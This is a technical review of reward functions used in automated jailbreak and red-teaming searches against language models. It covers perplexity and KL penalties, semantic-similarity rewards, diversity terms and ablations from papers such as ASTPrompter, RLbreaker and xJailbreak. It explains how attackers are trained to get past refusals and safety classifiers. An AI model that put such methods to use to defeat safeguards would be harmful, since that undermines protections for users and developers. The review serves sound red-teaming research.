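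In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend the prompt in chunks and keep its perplexity within a bound as it grows. They argue that fluency and success need not conflict, and that they do in older attacks because those attacks require the reply to begin with one exact opening. Few fluent prompts can produce that opening, they argue, but many can produce some reply with the desired meaning. Their attack succeeded on 99.71% of requests on average across 26 open models. This is good evidence that a search limited to fluent prompts can succeed, but they changed both the goal of the search and the way it builds prompts, so the figure does not show how much the perplexity bound alone affects success.

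### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

The fourth way applies to attackers that are themselves language models. Such an attacker π gives a probability to every prompt it could write, and training changes those probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they have moved from those of a reference model, usually the attacker as it was before training:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(*x*) − log π_ref(*x*)] over the prompts *x* that the attacker writes

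Training then maximises the average reward minus β × KL, which is the objective Guo and colleagues start from.

*PISmith* writes the KL divergence as the average of −log π_ref(*x*) over the attacker's prompts, minus the attacker's entropy, which measures how varied those prompts are. For each prompt, −log π_ref(*x*) equals its log-perplexity under the reference model times its number of tokens, so a KL penalty amounts to a perplexity penalty plus a bonus for variety. For example, if the attacker always writes the same prompt, and the reference model gives that prompt a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9. If the attacker divides its output evenly among 100 such prompts, the divergence is 2.3.

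When fluency and success conflict, the penalty makes unlikely prompts rarer without forbidding them. The optimal attacker under this objective generates each prompt with probability proportional to π_ref(*x*) × exp(*R*(*x*)/β). The two pancake prompts differ by 60 nats in total surprisal and by 0.3 in reward, so the attacker would generate them equally often at β = 0.005. With a larger β, it would generate the natural one more often.

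Researchers disagree about whether to penalize the attacker for departing from the reference model. *Active Attacks* includes the penalty to keep prompts natural and comprehensible. *Red-Bandit* (2025) omits it to save computation. *PISmith* removes it because the reference is a general-purpose model with no training in attacks, and staying close to it makes new attacks harder to find. *PISmith* instead uses only an entropy bonus, which preserves variety but does not favour fluent text. Kwon and colleagues object because their attacker is supposed to generate each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, and multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability changes those proportions. *PISmith*'s argument is persuasive when only success matters, but it does not help a developer who wants to find failures that ordinary users might encounter.

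### ASTPrompter

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had that aim. It used a version of adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation and autonomous driving that looks for the likely ways a system can fail. Its main target was GPT-2, a 2019 model that continues text and was not trained to refuse. A toxic continuation counted as a failure. Each test began with a harmless Reddit comment, after which the attacker and the target took turns adding text for three rounds.

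If *s* is the conversation so far, *a* the attacker's turn (*n* tokens long) and *s*′ the target's reply, the reward is

*R* = α × *T*(*s*′) + ζ × *T*(*a*, *s*′) + γ × (1/*n*) log *p*(*a* | *s*)

Here *T* is a toxicity score between 0 and 1 from the Detoxify classifier. The α term scores the target's reply alone. The ζ term scores the attacker's turn and the reply together, to catch pairs that are toxic only in combination. The γ term is the negative log-perplexity of the attacker's turn under the target model, so it is a weighted penalty on average surprise.

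The attacker was a second copy of GPT-2. Hardy and colleagues trained it with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which learns from pairs of texts instead of from scores. The attacker writes two versions of its turn, the target replies to both, and the version with the higher reward wins. Both versions then serve as starting points for the next round, so three rounds produce seven pairs. For each pair the loss is

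(*h* − 1/(2β))²

where *h* measures how far training has shifted the log-probabilities in favour of the winner, compared with the original model. The loss is lowest at a fixed shift, so training has no reason to increase it forever, and this limits the drift from the original model. ASTPrompter therefore combines a perplexity penalty with a restraint on drift, though a loose one. With β = 0.01, the loss aims for a shift of 50 nats.

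GPT-2 seldom produces toxic text by chance, which would have made learning slow. Hardy and colleagues therefore replaced about half the pairs with examples from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They split each prompt at a random point, gave the attacker the first part, and counted the original ending as better than the attacker's.

They compared the result with GPT-2 without any training, with a copy fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts, and with prompts that people had written to provoke chatbots. They also retrained the attacker with parts of the method removed. These are the averages against GPT-2:

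| Attacker | Log-perplexity of prompt | Toxicity of reply | Toxicity of prompt and reply together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.095 | 0.331 | 0.853 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 3.082 | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 4.049 | 0.117 | 0.253 |
| Human-written prompts | 4.447 | 0.054 | 0.145 |
| ASTPrompter without γ term | 3.971 | 0.736 | 0.932 |
| ASTPrompter without α term | 2.887 | 0.297 | 0.829 |
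| ASTPrompter without ζ term | 2.747 | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| ASTPrompter without RealToxicityPrompts | 3.038 | 0.236 | 0.753 |

The trained attacker's prompts had a perplexity of about 22, almost the same as the untrained model's, but the replies to them were more than nine times as toxic. Against the larger GPT-2 XL, the average toxicity of the replies rose from 0.037 to 0.441, while the log-perplexity of the prompts rose only from 3.455 to 3.547. These results come from one training run per setting.

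The perplexity term kept the prompts more fluent, as Hardy and colleagues intended, but it also made the replies less toxic. Without the term, the prompts' perplexity rose to about 53 and the toxicity of the replies more than doubled.

The other two terms show a weakness in the reward. Removing the α term, the only one that scores the target's reply separately, made little difference. Removing the ζ term left the attacker barely better than the untrained one. Hardy and colleagues explain that toxic replies were too rare for the attacker to learn from them alone. But the ζ term also rewards the attacker for writing toxic text itself, regardless of the target's reply, and they acknowledge that their attackers generally did so. This poorly fits the aim of finding failures in ordinary conversation.

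The human-written prompts had a perplexity of about 85, far above the 22 for GPT-2's own text. In this experiment, low perplexity therefore meant that a prompt resembled GPT-2's output rather than human writing. An attacker built on GPT-2 XL produced prompts with a perplexity of only 3.4 when targeting GPT-2 XL, and the replies had an average toxicity of 0.192. Hardy and colleagues found this attacker's text more fluent and regard the result as another point on the trade-off between fluency and toxicity.

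Later work has moved to harder targets. A later version of ASTPrompter attacks Llama-3.1 8B, whose unsafe replies often contained no slurs or swearing. Lian and colleagues attack models trained to refuse, including GPT-5, and require the reply to fulfil the request, not just be toxic. The treatment of fluency has changed too. Thompson and Sklar use several reference models, and Kwon and colleagues put a limit on the least likely tokens; both methods address ways a single average can mislead. The trade-off in the table was measured on one older model and one task, so its size may not carry over.

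### Compliance and meaning

Any search that measures fluency also needs a measure of success, because a prompt's perplexity is the same whether the chatbot answers or refuses. If perplexity were the whole reward, the search would produce the most predictable text it could find, which would probably be repetitive. Perplexity also does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The fluent attacks collected in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) had perplexities at or below those of harmless prompts.

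Perplexity also doesn't show whether a rewritten prompt still makes the original request. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A fluency penalty would favour the second sentence, which reverses the meaning of the first, over the third, which only misspells a word. For this reason, *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), on judging whether a message has kept its meaning in transmission, accepts perplexity only as a supporting measure. If an attacker rewrites the request for the pancake recipe as a fluent request for a waffle recipe, the chatbot will answer, and the prompt will score well on both perplexity and refusal keywords. To detect the change, the scoring function has to compare either the new prompt or the reply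 with the original request.

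## Analysis of rewards based on semantic similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts of similar meaning usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how well two vectors *u* and *v* agree is their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Dividing by both vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

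Searches for adversarial prompts use this one formula for three different purposes:

| Texts compared | What the search does with the cosine | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The target's reply and a stored answer to the same request | Raises it | A reply with the forbidden content |
| The rewritten prompt and the original request | Keeps it high | A prompt that still asks for the same thing |
| The new prompt and earlier prompts | Lowers it | A varied set of prompts |

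A paper that reports "semantic similarity" may mean any of these, and a good value for one goal implies nothing about the others.

### Comparing the reply with a stored answer

Chen and colleagues used a reply's similarity to a stored reference answer as their training reward. This reward is dense and needs only the text of the reply, but using it assumes that replies closer to the reference answer are better. An embedding combines everything about a text, including its topic, in one vector, so a refusal can score well because it is usually on topic.

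To illustrate the problem with invented vectors, suppose an embedding had only three axes: topic (how much the text is about the house pancakes), compliance (positive if it gives a recipe, negative if it declines) and method (positive for baking powder, negative for yeast).

| Text | (Topic, compliance, method) | Cosine with stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer: the baking-powder recipe | (3, 1, 1) | 1 |
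| Refusal to share the house pancake recipe | (3, −1, 0) | 8/√110 ≈ 0.76 |
| Correct recipe for the kitchen's yeast version | (2, 1, −2) | 5/√99 ≈ 0.50 |

At the cutoff of 0.7 that Mohammedalamen and colleagues used for their sparse reward, the search would accept the refusal and reject the recipe. A dense reward has the same problem because it gives the refusal a higher score than the recipe.

The refusal scores well because agreement on topic adds 9 to the numerator, while disagreement on compliance subtracts only 1. Doubling the compliance coordinate in every vector would change the cosines to 0.37 for the refusal and 0.62 for the yeast recipe. The recipe would then correctly rank above the refusal, but it would still fall below the cutoff. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled coordinates, so a researcher can't simply increase the one for compliance. The example shows only that the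 error is possible. How often it happens depends on the embedding model, the stored answers and the target.

### BERTScore and the agreeing opening

*Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad, 2024) uses a similarity reward to try to adapt GCG suffixes to a new model without using that model's gradients. GCG can optimise a suffix on an open model, but the suffix may work less well on another model that returns only text.

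Their reward is BERTScore, which gives each token its own context-dependent vector instead of giving the whole text one vector. It then matches every token with the most similar token in the other text, by cosine. The average best match over the reply's tokens is the precision *P*, the average over the reference's tokens is the recall *R*, and the score combines them:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

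The attacker was distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters. Bahrami Karkevandi and colleagues froze it and trained only a small added network with one hidden layer. They first trained this network to reproduce suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna-7B, then ran 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning against Mistral-7B-Instruct. The reward was the BERTScore between Mistral's reply and a reference sentence. They trained on 100 requests and held out another 400 for testing.

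Before reinforcement learning, a single GCG suffix, optimised on Vicuna for all the training requests, succeeded against Mistral on 88% of those requests and 87% of the test requests. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 93% and 91%, which is five more of the 100 training requests and about 16 more of the 400 test requests.

These gains do not show that the target gave better answers. The reference was an agreeing opening of the kind GCG uses, so the reward measured whether the reply sounded like agreement. The success metric checked replies against a list of refusal phrases. Bahrami Karkevandi and colleagues concede that this is not a robust test, though they cite earlier evidence that it comes close to human judgement. A reply that agreed and then said nothing useful would score well on both the reward and the success metric. The researchers also compared the trained attacker only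 with GCG, not with the same attacker trained under another reward, so the gain may come from training against Mistral rather than from BERTScore in particular.

BERTScore can also score a refusal above an answer when the reference is short. Suppose the reference is "Sure, here is the house pancake recipe", identical words match at 1, and every other best match is 0.5. The refusal "I can't share the house pancake recipe" shares four of its seven words with the reference, so precision, recall and *F*₁ are all about 0.79. A 70-word reply that opens with the reference and goes on to give the recipe has a recall of 1, but 63 of its words have no identical match in the reference, so its precision is 0.55 and its *F*₁ is 0.71. Scoring only the start of the reply would avoid this, but the score would then ignore the recipe.

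### Aiming at a meaning instead of exact words

The case for rewarding semantic similarity is stronger when the alternative is requiring GCG's exact opening. Yang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *SEMINAR*, argue that an exact target is too rigid because suffixes optimised for it generalise poorly and the target model often ends up giving a stock refusal. They use a loss based on similarity in meaning, so that differently worded agreement also counts. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* also criticises exact targets, partly because they require a lot of computation.

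*SEMINAR* also gives the early tokens of the reply more weight, to correct the token shift that Zhou and colleagues described. (The weights fall along a cosine curve, which is unrelated to cosine similarity.) Yang and colleagues report that the combination of semantic similarity and this weighting beat earlier attacks and transferred well to other models, so its advantage can't be credited to similarity alone.

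A looser target admits more good replies but can also admit bad ones. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in models that read both images and text. Its loss is the cosine distance between the embedding the model is expected to produce at each position and a weighted blend of the embeddings in the rest of the target text. With fixed weights, the attack could produce replies that did not refuse but were irrelevant. A blend of several tokens' vectors may not represent any of them. The paper's remedy was to let the weights vary, so that each position concentrates on the part of the target closest to it in meaning.

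### Keeping the meaning of a rewritten prompt

Researchers measured how well attacks preserved the meaning of a text before they began attacking chatbots. In attacks on text classifiers, they changed a few words in an input, such as a favourable film review, so that the classifier would label it unfavourable. The new label is an error only if the edited review is still favourable, so the attack needs a way to check that the edits haven't changed the review's meaning.

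*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that finds the words that matter most to the classifier and replaces them one at a time. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it in an embedding built to find synonyms. The new sentence's similarity to the original, measured with Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) embeddings, must also exceed a second threshold. If several replacements fool the classifier, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. TextFooler therefore uses similarity as a constraint and a tie-breaker, and cannot trade it for attack success.

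The sentence check made the attack harder on short film reviews. The attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model trained as a classifier, to 11.5% with the check and 6.2% without it. The average similarity was 0.65 with the check and 0.58 without it. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs averaging eight words, the check made little difference, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the encoder being less sensitive to changes of meaning in such short texts.

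Across their datasets and models, average similarity closely tracked the share of changed words (*r*² of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for sentence pairs). They took this as a sign that both measures are useful, but a score that mostly reflects how many words changed may miss a single word that reverses the meaning.

Another weakness is that small changes can add up if the check compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. Jin and colleagues describe a comparison with the original, but their printed algorithm uses the previous version. If two successive edits each leave a cosine of 0.9 with the previous version, the cosine with the original can be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. After three such edits, it can be as low as 0.22.

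Human judges rated film reviews rewritten by the TextFooler attack 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to asking about similarity, since people may call two sentences similar simply because few words differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. TextFooler scored 3.28. One rewrite replaced "riveting" with "baffling". When a rewrite turns praise into criticism, the classifier is right to change its verdict, so the attack has not exposed an error.

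Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds, a cosine of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. They also removed the checks one at a time:

| | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original attack | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter attack | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success, original attack | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
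| Success, stricter attack | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Success, stricter attack without sentence check | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Success, stricter attack without word check | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

Success fell by at least 71 percentage points. Stricter thresholds also reject some harmless substitutions, so some of the lost successes were valid, but the original figures clearly depended on changes that readers did not accept. The last row is the most relevant to chatbots, because searches against them usually rewrite whole sentences and have no word-by-word check. Even with a sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar checker, the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

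The thresholds also distort comparisons between attacks. A genetic search had a lower published success rate than TextFooler, but a slightly higher one when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both (95.0% against 91.1% with loose thresholds, and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones).

These cutoffs don't carry over directly to attacks on chatbots, because they are specific to particular encoders and to attacks that swap single words. Adding a story that leads up to the request for the pancake recipe may greatly lower the cosine similarity without changing the request, and a threshold of 0.98 would probably reject the resulting prompt.

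### The similarity weight in RL-ATTACK

*RL-ATTACK* moves similarity out of the constraint and into the reward:

*R* = α × success term + (1 − α) × USE similarity

The success term has three variants, all based on a classifier's confidence in the correct label before the edit (*p*) and after it (*p*′). Variant A is the drop in confidence, *p* − *p*′. Variant B applies a sigmoid function to the drop, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Variant C is *p*(*p* − *p*′), which is larger for the same drop when the classifier was more confident before the edit.

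At the same α, similarity counts for much more under variant B than under variant A. Under variant A, lowering the confidence from 1 to 0 gives a reward α higher than leaving it unchanged. Under variant B, the difference is only 0.23α, because the sigmoid is 0.5 for no drop and 0.73 for a drop of 1.

For attacks on chatbots, the confidence comes from Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that evaluates the prompt during training in place of the target. Its confidence that a request is unsafe falls if the attacker disguises the request or makes it harmless. Checking that the prompt keeps its original meaning is therefore more important.

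The experiment covered 99 settings: three variants, eleven values of α from 0 to 1, and limits of three, five or ten edited tokens. The share of replies still judged safe ranged from 64% to 80%, with no consistent advantage for any variant, weight or limit. At α = 0 the reward contains no success term, so that setting should have been clearly worse. Either the reward had little influence on the result or the test was too small to show it. With 50 prompts, a share of 71% has a standard error of about six points, which is larger than the standard deviation of 3.5 points across settings.

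The final reward uses α = 1, which switches the similarity term off. Even so, the edited prompts stayed very close to the originals, with USE similarities of 0.96 to 0.99 on AdvBench, a standard set of forbidden requests, probably because at most three tokens could be edited. PAIR, an older method in which a language model rewrites the whole prompt, scored 0.44 to 0.60. This gap reflects how much text each method changes, which may not match how much the meaning changes.

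Higher similarity did not always mean lower success in this comparison. *RL-ATTACK* left fewer replies judged safe than PAIR in four of six pairings of target and judge. The largest exception was GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, with Llama Guard as judge, where 92.6% of replies were judged safe under *RL-ATTACK* and 77.6% under PAIR. *JailBound* (2025), an attack on models that take images and text, measures the effect more directly by removing only the semantic constraint, which raised success from 91.4% to 95.2%. The constraint therefore lowered success by about four points there, compared with more than 70 in Morris and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the effect of preserving meaning depends heavily on how strict the constraint is.

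### Position and intent in xJailbreak

Lee, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *xJailbreak*, give two reasons for building meaning into the reward. Earlier reinforcement-learning rewards carried too little information, whereas a prompt's position in embedding space provides a graded signal. Rewriting also tends to change what a prompt asks for, which a judge that reads only the reply may miss. Their reward is

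*R* = 0.2 × position score + 0.8 × intent score

The position score is based on embeddings of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with similar wording. It measures how far a new prompt lies along the line from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless one, with zero at the midpoint. The assumption is that a target will answer more readily when a prompt's embedding resembles those of harmless prompts. For the intent score, a language model, rather than cosine similarity, is used to compare the rewritten prompt with the original. It returns −1 for unrelated, 0 for somewhat related and 1 for very similar. The two scores counterbalance each other, since an unrelated, harmless question about waffles would score well on position but badly on intent.

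The balance between position and intent is hard to establish. Lee and colleagues justify the low weight on position by saying that its score usually lies between 5 and 10. At those values, position adds 1 to 2 to the reward and outweighs intent. But they also give a formula that compresses the score with a logarithm. Under that formula, the harmless centre scores only about 0.7, and a prompt would have to be about 147 times as far from the midpoint as the harmless centre is to score 5.

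They tested the attacker on 100 requests with four models from 2024. A success required a reply with no refusal keyword, a valid answer and a preserved intent. They also tested RL-JACK, an earlier attacker that trains on reference-answer similarity:

| Attacker | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 80% | 63% | 78% | 75% |
| Without intent score | 74% | 31% | 60% | 47% |
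| Without position score | 64% | 58% | 36% | 63% |
| Random choice of edits | 77% | 62% | 63% | 73% |
| RL-JACK | 70% | 45% | 59% | 63% |

Choosing edits at random beat training on either score alone with all four models, and it came within three requests of the full reward on three of them. Only GPT-4o-mini benefited substantially from training on the full reward. These results support a weaker claim than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that every component matters. Random choice also beat RL-JACK with every model, so *xJailbreak*'s lead over RL-JACK is not good evidence against reference-answer similarity. That lead may come more from the rewriting instructions, two of which Lee and colleagues had changed.

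Other results also suggest that training was unstable. The attacker trained on intent alone preserved intent less well than the one trained on both scores, for every target. As the weight on position increased, success on the validation requests rose from 44% at 0 to 88% at 0.1, fell to 44% at 0.4 and 5% at 0.9, and rose again to 75% at 1. The same language model rated intent for both the reward and the final metric, which gave attackers trained on the intent score an advantage in the test.

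### Similarity as a penalty for repetition

To keep an attacker from settling on a few successful prompts, a diversity term compares each new prompt *x* with the *m* prompts before it:

diversity term = −(1/*m*) Σ cos(*x*, *xⱼ*)

where each cosine is between the embeddings of the two prompts. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, combine such a term with SelfBLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a prompt shares with earlier ones. "Give me the pancake recipe" and "How does the kitchen make its flapjacks?" share almost no wording, so SelfBLEU treats them as different, while an embedding should place them close together. (Their printed formula adds up the cosines without dividing by *m*. After 1,000 prompts with an average similarity of 0.3, that sum would be 300, far more than a success score that cannot exceed 1.)

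They trained one attacker against a fixed model and another against a defender that was itself learning, then tried both on three target models. With prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, the diversity terms had these effects:

| Training opponent | Success without terms | Success with terms | Diversity without terms | Diversity with terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 37.7% | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.88 |
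| Learning | 45.1% | 48.6% | 0.52 | 0.70 |

With the diversity terms, the attacker succeeded somewhat less often against a fixed model but more often against one that was learning, and results on two other datasets followed the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the fixed model was too easy to attack for the attacker to learn prompts that were both varied and strong. The diversity terms also improved the defender, whose rate of unsafe replies on the same data fell from 9.3% to 4.5%. This improvement is the better argument for the terms if the search is meant to train a safer model.

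Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, separated the effect of the penalty from that of the training loop, in which attacker, defender and evaluator take turns learning. Their penalty grows slightly faster than the similarity itself, so near-copies lose the most. They tested the attackers on an easy target, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and a hard one, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Diversity | Success, easy target | Success, hard target |
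|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Without the loop or the penalty, the attacker settled on fixed templates that worked almost every time on the easy target and almost never on the hard one. The loop did far more than the penalty to prevent this. The diversity score favours attackers trained with the penalty because it is built from the same two similarities. However, success on the hard target is an independent check, and it ranks the four attackers in the same order.

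Penalising repetition can conflict with preserving meaning. If two rewrites of a request each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62. With Morris and colleagues' sentence threshold of 0.98, that minimum rises to 0.92, so a diversity term computed from the same embedding can vary very little. Tan and colleagues avoid the conflict by using embeddings only to detect repetition and a language model to check whether the prompt still pursues the original goal. A prompt can then move far from the original in embedding space, provided it passes this check.

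## Experiments that vary the reward

Researchers can find out what a reward contributes by running the same search twice with different rewards, keeping the target, the edits, the number of queries and the stopping rule the same. The final test of success should favour neither reward. It is also useful to include a run that ignores the reward. Lee and colleagues did this by choosing edits at random, which worked better than training on either half of their reward. Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions.

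### Keywords against similarity

In 2024, Chen and colleagues made an early comparison of rewards using RLbreaker, their search method that picks edits to a prompt. Each prompt consists of a request and a template around it. GPT-3.5 carries out the five possible edits, which change only the template. The reward is the similarity between the target model's reply and a stored answer. Each request has one stored answer, taken from a model without safety training.

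To test the reward, they kept the edits and the network the same but replaced the similarity reward with one based on refusal keywords. They attacked Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. GPT-4 judged fewer attacks successful with the keyword reward. They show the difference in a plot but do not give the numbers.

This comparison isolates the reward fairly well, because GPT-4 scored both attackers and neither was trained on its scores. But one reward is binary and detects refusals, while the other is graded and measures closeness to an answer. Chen and colleagues credit similarity both for measuring relevance and for being dense, and their experiment cannot separate these two effects.

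Two other variants tested the choice of edits. Choosing edits at random did worse than choosing them with the trained network, so training had some effect here. A network that picked single tokens instead of edits never succeeded. The paper's main text lists the similarity reward for this variant, but the appendix lists the keyword reward, so its failure is weak evidence about either reward.

GPT-4 also ends the search at test time, which can inflate success rates. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, an attacker that fails all 30 of its tries at a request still has a 26% chance of being credited with a success. The stopping rule affects both rewards in the ablation, so it matters more for the absolute rates than for the comparison. When Chen and colleagues gave five rival attacks the same stopping rule on Llama-2-7B, the rivals' success rates rose by 0.3 to 7.5 percentage points.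 The best of them reached 58%, against 74% for RLbreaker.

### How far the scores disagree

Chen and colleagues scored RLbreaker and the five rivals in several ways. These are the results on Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023:

| Attack | Average similarity to stored answer | Success by keywords | Success by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker | 0.80 | 10.1% | 52.5% |
| GPTFuzzer (genetic search) | 0.70 | 0.9% | 15.0% |
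| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 0.68 | 26.5% | 14.7% |
| Cipher (requests in code) | 0.70 | 16.7% | 10.9% |
| GCG | 0.60 | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| PAIR | 0.70 | 42.5% | 0.9% |

PAIR is the best attack by the refusal-keyword measure but the worst by GPT-4's judgement, with about three successes in roughly 300 requests. Its average semantic similarity was the second highest and matches the 0.7 cutoff at which RLbreaker ends a training episode, so many of PAIR's replies would probably have counted as successes in training.

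Keywords have the opposite problem with RLbreaker. On Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 accepted a reply to every request, but only 32.5% of the replies passed the keyword test. Chen and colleagues found that these replies often contain both a refusal and an answer. In the pancake case, the chatbot might write a scene in which the head chef says "I cannot share that" and an apprentice then recites the recipe. A keyword reward gives this reply 0, so an attacker trained on keywords would learn to avoid some of the templates that work best. That may explain part of the drop in the ablation.

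A high similarity score doesn't guarantee a high rate of judged success either. On Mixtral, both genetic searches had higher average similarity than RLbreaker (0.79 and 0.77 versus 0.75) but lower rates of judged success (57% and 68% versus 100%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a target can answer a request in a way that differs from the stored answer, like the yeast version of the pancake recipe.

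The ranking of the attacks thus depends on the metric used to score them, and the ranking of two rewards may too. If the ablation had used keywords as its final metric, the keyword reward could well have ranked first.

Bad stored answers did little harm to RLbreaker. Chen and colleagues replaced 10% and then 20% of the stored training answers with a stock refusal, and the judged success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 74.1% to 72.5% and then 71.3%. With about 300 test requests, each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so both drops could be due to chance.

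### Graded against thresholded similarity

Mohammedalamen and colleagues, at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, came closer to separating density from meaning in May 2026. They rebuilt RLbreaker and trained it on 20 requests with two versions of the similarity reward, one graded and one with a cutoff at 0.7. The success rates are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

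| Target | Unmodified requests | Thresholded reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The paper concludes that success depends mainly on dense rewards and long episodes. This table poorly supports the claim about rewards. Across the four targets, the thresholded reward averaged 46.5% and the graded one 42.0%. The graded reward led slightly on the Llama models, with overlapping intervals, but trailed by 17 points on Qwen and 10 on Tiny-aya. Its only consistent advantage was that its results varied less from run to run.

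The claim about long episodes also holds only for some models. More edits per episode helped on the Llama models, but episodes of five edits did best on Qwen, and length made almost no difference on Tiny-aya.

The evidence for dense rewards is stronger when safety filters surround the target, because the graded reward did better in every such pairing. The filters replace anything they block with a fixed refusal, so for a given request, all blocked attempts have the same similarity to the stored answer and the graded reward cannot rank them. Its advantage presumably comes from replies that passed the filters but fell short of the cutoff. These runs lasted only 10,000 steps because they required so much computation. They show that learning was faster with the graded reward when filters were present, but this lead might not last in longer training.

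The Qwen result is still hard to reconcile with Mohammedalamen and colleagues' explanation that a thresholded reward fails where refusals are frequent. The explanation could still hold if it depends on how often the target refuses edited prompts. Each episode begins with a template that people wrote to jailbreak chatbots or one that the search derived from it, and Qwen may refuse plain requests but quickly comply when these templates are used. Short episodes succeeded on Qwen, which is consistent with this possibility, but the experiment does not test it.

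There is a further difficulty, because the paper defines its two rewards in two ways. In the main text, the graded reward is the average similarity across requests and the thresholded reward applies a cutoff to similarity. The appendix gives these formulas instead:

graded reward = (highest similarity among the requests) / *T*

thresholded reward = share of requests with similarity above 0.7 and no refusal keyword

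Here *T* is the number of steps in an episode. Suppose one template gets similarities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 on four cooking requests, and another gets 0.75 on all four. The appendix's graded reward is higher for the first template, because it counts only the best request. An average would be higher for the second, and so is the thresholded reward, which is 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second. If the experiment used the appendix's formulas, the thresholded reward may have done better on Qwen and Tiny-aya because it counts every request. The comparison would then not isolate the effect of density.

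Some of the stored answers may be refusals, which can inflate success rates, according to a footnote. This problem would matter more under the appendix's graded reward, which takes a maximum over the batch. If one stored answer were a refusal, a chatbot that refuses everything would closely match it, and the graded reward would be near its highest value whenever the corresponding request was in the batch. Chen and colleagues' test with replaced answers does not rule this out, because their reward scores each reply only against its own stored answer.

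The final metric also favours the attacker trained on the appendix's thresholded reward. It counts a reply as a success if its similarity is at least 0.7 and it contains no refusal word, which is almost exactly that reward. The other attacker trained on a substitute for this measure. Mohammedalamen and colleagues left out language-model judges because of evidence that they are unreliable under attack, so no independent measure confirms either result. Their one printed example shows the risk of relying on this metric alone. The request is about teaching children to use firearms, and the reply counted as a success, with a similarity of 0.93, tells the reader to check local law, store guns safely and find a qualified instructor.

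Two smaller experiments changed the size of the reward. In the first, the attacker received a bonus of 10 or 20, once per episode, when the average similarity passed a threshold. By the appendix's formula, an episode's graded rewards add up to at most 1, so the bonus should have dominated them and made the reward behave much like a thresholded one. The bonus brought no measurable gain on any target, and on Qwen the attacker did slightly better without it. This is hard to reconcile with the thresholded reward's 17-point lead on Qwen, unless the attacker seldom earned the bonus or something other than the threshold caused the lead.

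The second experiment subtracted 1 from the similarity, so the reward ran from −1 to 0. If every episode has the same number of steps, this lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Success still fell, most on Qwen. The training was therefore sensitive to changes that add no information, and some of the differences in the main table may have a similar cause.

The study uses unmodified requests as its control and has no run with random edits, so the rise from 16% to 63% on Qwen combines the effects of the hand-written templates and training.

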